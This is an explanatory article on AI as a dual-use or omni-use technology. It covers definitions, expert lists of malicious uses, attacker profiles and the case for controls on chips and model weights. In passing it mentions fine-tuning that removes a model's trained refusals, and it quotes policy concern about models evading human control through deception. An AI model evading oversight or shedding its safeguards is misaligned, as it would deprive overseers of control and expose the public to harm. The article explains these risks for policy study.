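# AI as a dual-use or omni-use technology, and its spread to malicious actors

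## What dual-use and omni-use mean when said of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as planning, writing software or recognising a face. Policymakers often call it a dual-use technology. In export law, the phrase means that an item has both civilian and military uses. In research ethics, it means that the same knowledge or tool can do good or harm. For example, people can use facial recognition to find a lost child or a dissident. Some writers prefer the term "omni-use" because people can use AI for almost any purpose, so nobody can list the harmful uses in advance or separate them from the rest.

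Many governments and companies want to keep dangerous capabilities from malicious actors, meaning people, groups or states that set out to harm others. These are mainly terrorists, criminals and authoritarian governments. The choice of word matters to this effort because "dual-use" suggests an item that officials can put on a list of restricted goods, while "omni-use" suggests a general-purpose technology like electricity, which is harder to restrict.

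### The two senses of dual-use

The export-law sense of "dual-use" came first. Governments list goods, by technical specification, that companies may not export without a licence, and officials consider the buyer and the intended use before granting one. Article 2 of EU Regulation 2021/821, which governs export controls, defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The definition expressly includes items that can help someone design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. *Double-edged tech*, from the Centre for Future Generations, bases a very similar definition on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. The usual justification for such controls, according to Security and Human Rights Monitor's *Controlling the Export of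 Digital and Emerging Technologies*, is regional and international security, especially preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

The other meaning comes from the life sciences. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, examined experiments that might help cure a disease but might also teach someone to spread one. The concern was research that, based on current knowledge, could reasonably lead to results that others might misuse. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compares this sense, which it describes as a dilemma of high risk and high benefit, with the sense in the US export rules, which it describes as a civil–military dilemma. It finds nothing in the biologists' definition that excludes AI.

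Military use of AI is not always harmful, and harmful use is not always military. An army that translates its canteen menus with AI harms nobody, while a gang that clones a voice to defraud a pensioner does harm with no military purpose. Export officials ask who is buying an item, while a research ethicist asks whether to run an experiment or publish its results. Discussions of terrorists and criminals mostly use the ethicist's sense of the term, though they often borrow the vocabulary of export control.

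### What a model is, and who can run it

Most of the current debate concerns foundation models, large models that a developer trains on very broad data and that others adapt for many purposes. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the output fits the text, code or images in the training data. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Converging Risks* (2026) that access to the weights can allow others to copy, modify or misuse a powerful system. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes far less data and computing power than the original training. It can turn a general model into a legal assistant, and it can also make a model answer questions that its developer had trained it to refuse.

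A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. It runs on the user's own machines, so the developer cannot monitor its use or recall the copies. Safeguards are measures that make a model or its provider refuse, block or detect harmful use. Developers train some refusals into the weights, and providers add account checks and filters on requests and answers. A downloaded model includes only the trained refusals, and the user can weaken them by fine-tuning.

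Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than without it. Testing the model alone cannot measure uplift, because it depends on what people achieve with the model. For example, the Federation of American Scientists notes that a high score on virology questions does not establish that a model can help a user carry out harmful biological work.

### How the word came to AI

In February 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long forecast of how criminals, terrorists and governments might abuse the technology. It used "dual use" in both senses, for technologies with peaceful and military aims "or, more generally, to both beneficial and harmful ends". It compared AI with chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology, fields that each have a mixture of binding law and informal norms, such as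 review before publication. OpenAI's summary, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI*, listed acknowledging AI's dual-use nature among the report's main recommendations. It applied the biologists' programme to computer science by asking researchers to examine their own projects for ways malicious actors could misuse them.

The phrase entered US policy on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" by a chain of conditions. A developer had to have trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). It had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters, which for practical purposes means weights, and to be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to show, or be easy to modify so that it would show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk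 to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- permitting a model to evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

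Two details made the definition broad. The wording about easy modification covered models that become dangerous only after fine-tuning. The closing sentence also covered models whose providers had added safeguards against the dangerous abilities, so a developer could not avoid the label by training its model to refuse.

The definition combined breadth (many contexts, broad data) with a short list of feared abilities, and despite its name it had little to do with the civil–military divide. The third ability on the list, evading human control, does not require a malicious user. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposed a system for reporting such abilities to the US government, borrowed the order's wording because there was no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability and the older definitions conflicted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025,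 so the definition no longer carried legal duties. The EU's AI Act instead sets rules for "general-purpose AI models" and excludes purely military systems from its scope. As the Centre for Future Generations points out, it does not use the term "dual-use" for AI models.

### Omni-use and *The Coming Wave*

The term "omni-use" is newer than "dual-use". In June 2019, Jack Clark called drones "an omni-use platform" in *Import AI 151*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, and expected their progress to show how hard it is to control the use and spread of AI. Two months later, *The US–China trade–tech stand-off* (Dekker and Okano-Heijmans, 2019), a study of export control for the Dutch institute Clingendael, urged European governments to recraft their controls and referred to "so-called 'omni-use' emerging technologies", which suggests that the term was already in use. *What Is Happening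 Now* (Sasakawa Peace Foundation, 2026) cites a later article by the same two researchers for the term. It explains omni-use, from the Latin *omnis*, as a condition in which technologies no longer fit the split between military and civilian and their possible uses become nearly unlimited.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, introduced the term "omni-use" to a wide audience in 2023 with *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar. The book argues that almost every basic technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect the same of AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, and they ask whether anyone can contain them. The book's glossary defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Suleyman and Bhaskar name four features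 that make AI and synthetic biology harder to contain than earlier technologies.

Omni-use refers to a technology's breadth of uses. Suleyman and Bhaskar infer it from generality, calling the new technologies "inherently general and therefore omni-use". Asymmetry means that a small group can do damage that once took an army or an industry. Hyper-evolution is the speed at which designs improve and costs fall, which leaves rules lagging behind current products. Autonomy means that systems act with less and less human direction. A technology can have one of these four features without another. A cheap poison is asymmetric without being omni-use, and office software has an enormous range of uses but very little asymmetry.

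An omni-use technology can surprise its inventors, as many inventions do, but it also has too many possible uses to list. In *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025), Suleyman recalls that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Edison lost control of how people used his machine, but it could only record and play sound, so a regulator could have listed most of its possible uses. Nobody can write such a list for an AI system that takes instructions in plain language about any subject.

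Reviewers criticised the book on other grounds. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs treated the idea of an omni-use, hyper-evolving technology as Suleyman's core analytical contribution, but they thought professional historians of technology would find the image of waves simplistic, and they called many of the containment proposals naive. Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain, judged in Æther-ASOR's review of *The Coming Wave* that the book overstates the threat, neglects the chance that societies will adapt gradually, and offers ten steps that are mostly out of reach. A more favourable review from NDU Press (2025) summarised the four features without disputing them. The term "omni-use" itself drew little criticism. The critics object to what Suleyman infers from it, and they have a point, because breadth of use does not by itself make a technology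 catastrophic.

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, agree that many AI systems can be called omni-use, and argue that AI also multiplies the power of other technologies. They contrast it with civilian flight technology, which can carry a missile but cannot design a new one, merge data from many sensors to pick a target, or coordinate a strike. AI can do all three. The contrast is fair, but it would be harder to draw with the computer, which engineers and armies used for design, sensor data and coordination long before the present models existed. AI therefore looks more like a large advance within computing than a break with all earlier technology.

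### General-purpose technology, and three views of where AI is going

Economists have an older term for technologies this broad. In the 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called a technology general-purpose if it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. Suleyman and Bhaskar draw on this idea when they define a wave as the spread of a generation of technology around a new general-purpose technology, and Worley counts 24 earlier ones in their book. "General-purpose" and "omni-use" describe much the same breadth, but economists coined the first to explain growth, and its definition doesn't cover harm. Writers on security adopted "omni-use" because they worried about who else would get the technology.

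Not everyone accepts the comparison with electricity. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists from the Manhattan Project, sorted current opinion on AI into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped and only appears general because of selective demonstrations and flawed tests. The "normal technology" camp thinks AI is powerful in the way electricity was. Factories gained from electricity only after their owners reorganised them, so this camp expects AI to change the world over decades, as institutions adapt. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that far exceed human abilities, perhaps within years, and that may escape human control.

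Each camp would treat the labels differently. The mirage view implies that "omni-use" is false. This is hard to reconcile with the Federation's own record that by May 2026 leading systems wrote and debugged software, analysed scientific material and produced realistic synthetic media, if unevenly. The normal-technology camp would accept both labels and see the danger in capable but brittle tools reaching less skilled people. The autonomous-power camp would object more fundamentally that both labels assume a user, and nobody would be using a system that pursued its own ends. The labels therefore apply to misuse by people.

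### One capability at four levels

Some of the disagreement over labels arises because people apply them to different things. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asked at what level the dual-use character of AI should be analysed and governed, and left the question open. There are at least four possible levels: AI as a field, a model, a capability of that model, and a single use. The search for flaws in software shows how the label that fits changes from one level to the next. A flaw here is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as reading other people's files.

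Saying that AI as a whole can find such flaws is true but not very informative. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI the quintessential dual-use technology because it applies to any intellectual task. By that reasoning AI is also omni-use, but so is mathematics. The paper draws a sharper contrast between AI, which is both widespread and potentially destructive, and two earlier technologies. Railways spread widely but had no destructive potential, and nuclear technology has great destructive capacity but has stayed relatively secure under government control. Even this comparison gives regulators little to act on, because they cannot license a whole field.

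A general model that can find flaws in code is omni-use. It finds them largely because it reads and writes code well, and the same skill lets it build a school's website. Trusilo and Danks give an example of a model being used for something far from its makers' plans. The US company Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on a tuned version of an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and there is no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for conflict. "Dual-use" better describes narrower models, such as one trained only to scan code for flaws, because they have few other uses.

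The term "dual-use" is most useful when applied to individual capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists defines a dual-use capability as one that can support beneficial or harmful uses depending on context, safeguards and user intent. Finding security flaws meets this definition because defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it, and attackers must find it before they can exploit it. It also meets the export-law definition, since armed forces conduct cyber operations too. Evaluators can also test for capabilities, and the revoked US order relied on them more than on any property of the field to identify models of concern.

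Neither label helps much in judging a single use. Suppose a bank hires a tester to probe its payment system with AI, and a gang probes the same system. Both may send the model identical requests and get identical answers, but only the tester has the bank's permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also depends on this difference, since it covers access "without authorization". The code that the model reads does not show who has permission. When anyone may lawfully inspect the software, defensive and criminal use differ only later, when the person who finds a flaw either reports it to the maker or saves it for an attack. A provider therefore cannot tell defence from crime from the request alone, and must also know something about the person asking.

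### What each label implies for control

Calling something dual-use invites the methods of export control, in which officials name an item, decide who may have it, and license exceptions. These methods require an item that officials can describe. The Centre for Future Generations doubts that they suit general-purpose AI, because even specialist testers struggle to establish its full range of abilities. It also expects confusion between institutions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is responsible for preventing the spread of chemical weapons whether or not AI helped to make them, but it is unclear whether that body or an AI regulator should act first on a model that could help. The rules also have a gap, because the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU regulation exclude software that is "generally available to the public", a description that fits open-weight models.

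The term "omni-use" suggests that lists are a poor way to control AI, but it doesn't imply any particular policy in their place. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation concludes that identifying and restricting dangerous research in advance is no longer enough, and it wants states, companies, universities and citizens to share oversight, with tracing and reporting for high-risk applications. Suleyman and Bhaskar also start from the breadth of AI's uses, and they call for a hard, nested set of constraints, from computer code up to international treaties. Someone who thought AI no more dangerous than electricity could also accept the label and conclude that the police should deal with bad uses as they arise.

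The label raises the question of how far developers are responsible for harmful uses of their models. Trusilo and Danks argue that people bear some responsibility for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended them. They add that the breadth of AI is so well known that its use in conflict is foreseeable in general, even where the particular case is not. They therefore reject the defence that developers who cannot list a model's harmful uses are no more answerable for them than a hammer manufacturer is for an assault. They would let developers reduce their responsibility by testing capabilities from several perspectives, placing watermarks in the weights, and monitoring and reporting conflict-related use. Their argument rebuts a defence based on ignorance alone, but their remedies vary in effectiveness. Monitoring works mainly for hosted models, and a watermark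 may help an investigator trace a model after the damage but does not stop anyone from running it.

The two labels are compatible, since a model can be omni-use while some of its capabilities are dual-use. But people who say "dual-use" tend to assume that a developer or a government can restrict a dangerous capability and leave the useful ones alone, while people who say "omni-use" tend to deny this. The answer probably differs from one capability to another. Finding software flaws is hard to restrict because the skill is so close to ordinary programming and so many people need it for legitimate work. Help with making a chemical weapon is easier to restrict because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for it, although it relies on the same chemistry as medicines and pesticides.

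## The malicious uses and actors that expert reports identify

Several groups of experts have listed the harmful uses of AI that worry them most, though no list can cover every harmful use of an omni-use technology. The lists agree on fraud, propaganda and hacking, but only some count surveillance and repression by governments as malicious use. The lists also come from different kinds of work, such as a workshop, a review of research and a survey, so a risk that ranks high on one may be missing from another for reasons unrelated to its danger.

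### The 2018 report: digital, physical and political security

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* presents the findings of that workshop and of later research by its 26 authors. It covers only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It is also limited to deliberate attempts to undermine the security of others, which excludes mass unemployment and wars that fast autonomous weapons might start by accident.

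The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* sorts threats by the kind of security under attack. Digital security covers hacking and deceptive messages written for a particular victim. Physical security covers attacks using drones and attacks on machines such as self-driving cars. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked video. The report describes the political threats as most serious in authoritarian states, but likely to damage public debate in democracies too.

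They also predicted that AI would change threats in three ways:

- It would expand existing threats, because software would do work that had required skilled people. A fraudster who had to choose between a thousand crude emails and ten well-researched ones could send a thousand well-researched ones.
- It would introduce new threats, such as a swarm of thousands of tiny drones that no human team could steer, or attacks on the AI systems that defenders use.
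- It would change the typical character of attacks, making them more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs later tested this scheme on other experts. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) surveyed about 15 specialists from government, universities, civil society and industry on how generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, had changed each domain. Nine of the 14 who answered on the digital domain thought it had introduced new threats, as did eight of 15 on the political domain but only three of 11 on the physical domain.

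The same group rated its concern about misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 members gave political misuse a 5, compared with nine of 15 for cyberattacks and one of 14 for physical attacks. The group is too small to represent the field, and Boulanin and colleagues noticed that members' backgrounds affected their answers. AI experts tended to stress what was new, while specialists in a threatened field compared AI with earlier technologies and saw less change. The literature on biological weapons shows a similar split. Many AI researchers worry that models will spread the knowledge needed to make them, but biosecurity experts reply that an attacker also needs intent, skill and money, and that such weapons were neither easy nor cheap for past state programmes to make.

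In 2020 Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London published a ranking of AI-enabled crimes from a workshop of experts. The experts compared the crimes by the harm to victims, the profit to criminals, how achievable each crime was and how hard it would be to stop. They ranked faked audio and video of real people highest.

### The four classes in the International AI Safety Report

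The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) has the most authoritative current list of malicious uses. Governments started the series after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The writing team had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. The report covers research published before December 2025 and divides malicious use into four classes.

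The first class is AI-generated content and criminal activity, which includes scams, blackmail, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues consider these harms well documented. In one experiment, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, which supports the London experts' choice of the top crime. But nobody knows how common these crimes are, because most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalism, and many victims are too embarrassed to report them. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, one of the few systematic sources, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent.

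The evidence that AI can influence and manipulate people is much stronger in the laboratory than in real life. In experiments, AI often changes people's minds at least as well as non-expert humans do. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found documented cases of AI manipulation but no sign that it was widespread. One reason may be that propagandists often spend more on distributing content than on producing it. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is labelled "AI-generated".

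Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI in cyberattacks. They could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, since better detection could also explain a rise in reported attacks. They think AI has very likely contributed to the growth of phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) and deepfakes, and has likely contributed to influence operations. They think AI has mattered less than other causes in the theft of data and passwords and in the development of new attack tools.

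The last class is biological and chemical weapons, where the evidence comes mainly from tests of models. The best models match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues remain unsure how much the models add to the danger, because an attacker still needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Direct tests could break national laws or weapons treaties, so researchers often measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

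The evidence is therefore strongest for frequent harms to individual victims and weakest for harms that could kill the most people. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may adopt ineffective measures, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. They also warn that including a risk in their report does not mean it is likely or severe. Their judgements on cyberattacks in particular need checking against newer evidence, because the models they assessed date from 2025 or earlier.

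### The MIT taxonomy and the survey of 272 experts

Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a broader classification out of other people's lists. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domain for malicious actors and misuse has three subdomains:

- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale;
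- cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm;
- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

The other six domains cover harms that need no malicious user, such as discrimination, job losses and technical failure. The taxonomy draws on earlier frameworks, so it is a good record of what experts have worried about, but it does not show how likely any of these harms are. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used the taxonomy to classify *Wall Street Journal* articles and noted that the malicious-use domain combines events that could shock a whole economy, such as large-scale disinformation, with frauds that hurt a single firm.

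Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare the 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can correct misunderstandings or change their minds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

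Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or human rights. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

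The experts estimated a 21% chance that weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 without new measures, and a 12% chance with practical measures. Weapons and cyberattacks scored 3.49 out of 5 for average severity, the same as two other risks. One was "dangerous capabilities", meaning that AI systems have abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. The other was a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44, so the order of the top five means little.

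Saeri and colleagues also let every expert, whatever their speciality, choose three top concerns from the full list. More experts chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) than any other concern, including concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%). Experts therefore place malicious use at or near the top of AI's risks, but not far above risks that involve no attacker.

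The 21% covers catastrophes such as a very costly wave of cybercrime as well as mass deaths, so it is not the chance that AI-assisted attackers kill a million people. During a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks were already costing more than $10 billion a year. The category also combines governments' autonomous weapons with lone attackers who misuse ordinary software.

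The choice of experts may also have raised the figures. They were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Some had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Earlier forecasting tournaments, which used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The different definitions explain some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. The survey is therefore better evidence of which risks specialists put first than of how likely any of them is.

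The experts also rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks. They gave most of the responsibility for reducing those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Where the lists disagree

The table shows where each classification places the main kinds of malicious use.

| Malicious use | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Bengio and colleagues | MIT taxonomy |
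|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and impersonation | Digital security | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Propaganda and political deception | Political security | Influence and manipulation | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |
| Hacking | Digital security | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm |
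| Biological and chemical weapons | No separate class | Biological and chemical risks | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm |
| Armed drones and autonomous weapons | Physical security | No class | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm |
| Surveillance and repression by governments | Political security | No class | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |

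Some of the differences are only in how the risks are grouped, but grouping can affect how people read the evidence. The MIT taxonomy puts hacking and biological weapons in one subdomain. Bengio and colleagues separate them and report that attackers already use AI for hacking, while its contribution to biological weapons is still uncertain. The Delphi survey gives both a single score, which hides that difference.

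The *International AI Safety Report* has no category for armed drones because it covers general-purpose AI, and a drone can follow a target with much narrower software. Boulanin and colleagues do treat armed drones as a form of misuse. They cite the Chinese manufacturer DJI, which opposes the use of its civilian drones as weapons, although armies have used them on a huge scale in Ukraine.

The most important disagreement is over governments that use AI against their own people. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) included "privacy-eliminating surveillance, profiling, and repression" among the threats to political security. The MIT taxonomy also names surveillance, but Saeri and colleagues shorten the subdomain to "disinformation & influence" in their charts, so the charts alone don't show that the experts rated surveillance. The taxonomy classifies concentration of power,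 a closely related problem, as a social and economic harm, not as misuse.

Bengio and colleagues do not give state surveillance its own category. The team says it narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise from the most advanced AI, leaving out subjects such as privacy and bias that the 2025 edition had covered. It refers readers to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, for broader concerns such as human rights. Police can track a dissident with years-old face recognition, so a review of the newest capabilities can easily miss that kind of harm. This narrower scope is a simpler explanation for the omission than political pressure, since the advisory panel, which includes nominees from China and Saudi Arabia as well as from democracies, gave only technical feedback.

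Whether repression counts as misuse also depends on the definition. Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as deliberate use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. By this definition, a government misuses a commercial chatbot if it writes propaganda with it. But if a company builds a camera network so that the secret police can find protesters, the police are not misusing it when they do so, because its creators intended that use. The three researchers apply the definition less strictly, since they listed surveillance as an example of political misuse when they questioned their experts.

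*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines malicious use as anything people do with the aim of making a person, a group or a society less secure. This definition includes the camera network, because the maker's wishes are irrelevant. But a government can claim to be protecting society from the people it watches. The paper assesses harm from the victim's point of view, and a murderer whom the police catch on camera could also call himself a victim. Separating policing from repression therefore requires an outside standard, such as human rights law.

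Letting governments decide who gets a dangerous capability is reasonable if the only malicious actors considered are criminals and terrorists. Counting repression as a malicious use also requires asking which governments can be trusted with that decision.

### What separates a lone attacker, a gang and a state

A list of harmful uses does not show who could carry them out, and AI companies often leave this vague too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared how 12 AI developers described possible attackers in their published safety policies. Magic described a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors without defining either term. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe any attackers.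 Leading developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, had mostly published no such descriptions, although they cannot recall a model after a malicious actor downloads it.

Zhang proposes that developers describe an attacker by six attributes before they test a model:

- skill with AI, from typing requests into a chatbot to altering a model's weights and inventing new methods;
- knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology or hacking, from none to mastery;
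- organisation, from a few people who do everything to an institution of 100 or more;
- equipment and facilities, from things that anyone can buy to large sites that the attacker controls;
- money, from under $1,000 to over $10 million;
- time, from less than a day to more than six months.

Zhang set the levels for money and time partly from past attacks. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 prices. Of 272 terrorism cases in the United States, about one in five involved ten days or less of planning. The cost figures are less reliable for the most expensive attacks because such attacks are rare and investigators struggle to reconstruct their finances.

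The attributes describe an attacker more clearly than a word like "moderate". Zhang's example of a lone attacker is a radicalised microbiology graduate with access to a shared university laboratory, less than $1,000 and several months to spare. The graduate knows the science but has little skill with AI, so a test should focus more on whether a model helps with planning than on whether it can teach biology. The example of a gang is five people with an informal leader, between $50,000 and $1 million, and a plan that takes less than a week. They can build software around a model but know little about their targets, so AI would help them mainly by filling gaps in their knowledge. Developers would learn little about either kind of attacker from a test that used beginners to represent both.

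Zhang gives no example of a state, but a state would seem to fit the highest levels. It can employ hundreds of specialists, run its own laboratories and cyber centres, and continue for years after a failure. Zhang also summarises a study by the research organisation RAND that makes a similar distinction among those who might steal model weights. RAND's scale rises from amateurs to skilled individuals with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and then to crime syndicates and insiders. The top two levels are the routine and the highest-priority operations of institutions with leading cyber capabilities, which in practice are mostly states.

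These groups sometimes have similar resources. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent about $69 million (in 2026 prices) on its sarin programme, a level of spending that Zhang associates with states.

Telling such a group from a government also requires knowing what it wants, but Zhang's taxonomy has no attribute for aims. The two examples mention ideology and profit only as background. This gap is serious because aims affect how an attacker responds to obstacles. A gang that wants money will probably give up a plan that costs more than it earns. A terrorist may accept a total financial loss, and even death, to kill or frighten people. A government may want to weaken a rival or stay in power, and it can change its own laws to permit what it does. The taxonomy was also designed only for cyberattacks and chemical, biological,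 radiological and nuclear weapons, not for fraud, propaganda or domestic repression.

The actors also differ in how much they depend on other people's AI. Zhang places the cost of training a leading model from scratch in the top band, above $10 million, which is far more than the microbiology graduate or the gang of five could afford. They must use someone else's model, so its developer's decisions about access and safeguards could hinder them. A wealthy state can train its own model and leave those safeguards out.

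## The case for keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of hostile hands

Non-proliferation is the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders. Its supporters want to exploit the fact that terrorists and gangs depend on other people's models. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the case at length in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI developers.

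Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might let one state dominate the rest. They do not trust deterrence to work on "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, because these actors are less predictable. They therefore want states to limit what rogue actors are able to do. They call AI dual-use, although they also say that it spans virtually every sector, which is close to what other writers mean by omni-use. They would restrict only a short list of AI capabilities.

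### From mass harm to scarce inputs

The argument starts from the claim that some AI capabilities could let a few people do harm that once took a state. Hendrycks and colleagues single out advanced hacking and expert-level virology. They point to Aum Shinrikyo, whose sarin attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000, and argue that a similar group could do far worse with AI, especially with a disease, which spreads by itself after a small release. They cite AI systems that outscore experts on virology tests, though such scores do not measure how much the systems would help an attacker. The evidence on hacking is more direct. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, described real cases of misuse in its September threat intelligence report and concluded that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

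Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues call a dangerous model "irreversibly proliferated" once its weights are public. They add that people often find ways to make a model more capable after its release, so a model that passed its safety tests may become dangerous later. Many people outside their camp also accept that release is irreversible. In the Delphi survey of 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues summarised the concern about dangerous capabilities as being that containment becomes infeasible once they spread. In a July 2026 statement opposing a ban on open-weight models, Anthropic wrote that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

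Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that defenders could offset the irreversibility by using the same models to protect everyone, because an attacker "needs to find only one overlooked vulnerability", while defenders have to fix them all. The operators of power grids and water systems often leave software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business. In biology, a vaccine or cure takes much longer to develop and distribute than a disease takes to spread.

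From this they derive a general rule that dual-use technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Their case therefore depends on facts that vary from field to field. They concede, for example, that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient than the software in a power station.

The last step in the argument is that states can guard the scarce things that advanced AI requires. Chips are easier to guard than ideas or data because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. If that relationship holds, a group without many chips cannot build a leading model of its own.

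### Chips, information and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three kinds of protection, each modelled on existing controls on weapons of mass destruction.

Compute security means knowing where the advanced chips are. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip's recipient, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if they crossed a forbidden border or if their authorisation expired. Governments already use chip controls against rival states, but these measures would aim to stop smuggling to terrorists and pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues want to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible. Officials measure shipments of it before and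 after transit, and allied governments share reports of suspicious activity.

Information security protects a model's weights and the research ideas behind them. The main reason to guard the weights is that anyone who has them can remove most safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues compare publishing the weights of a dangerous model to publishing a recipe for a biological weapon. They want companies to limit who can access the weights, governments to help vet staff, and states to agree never to release the weights of a model that matches an expert virologist's abilities.

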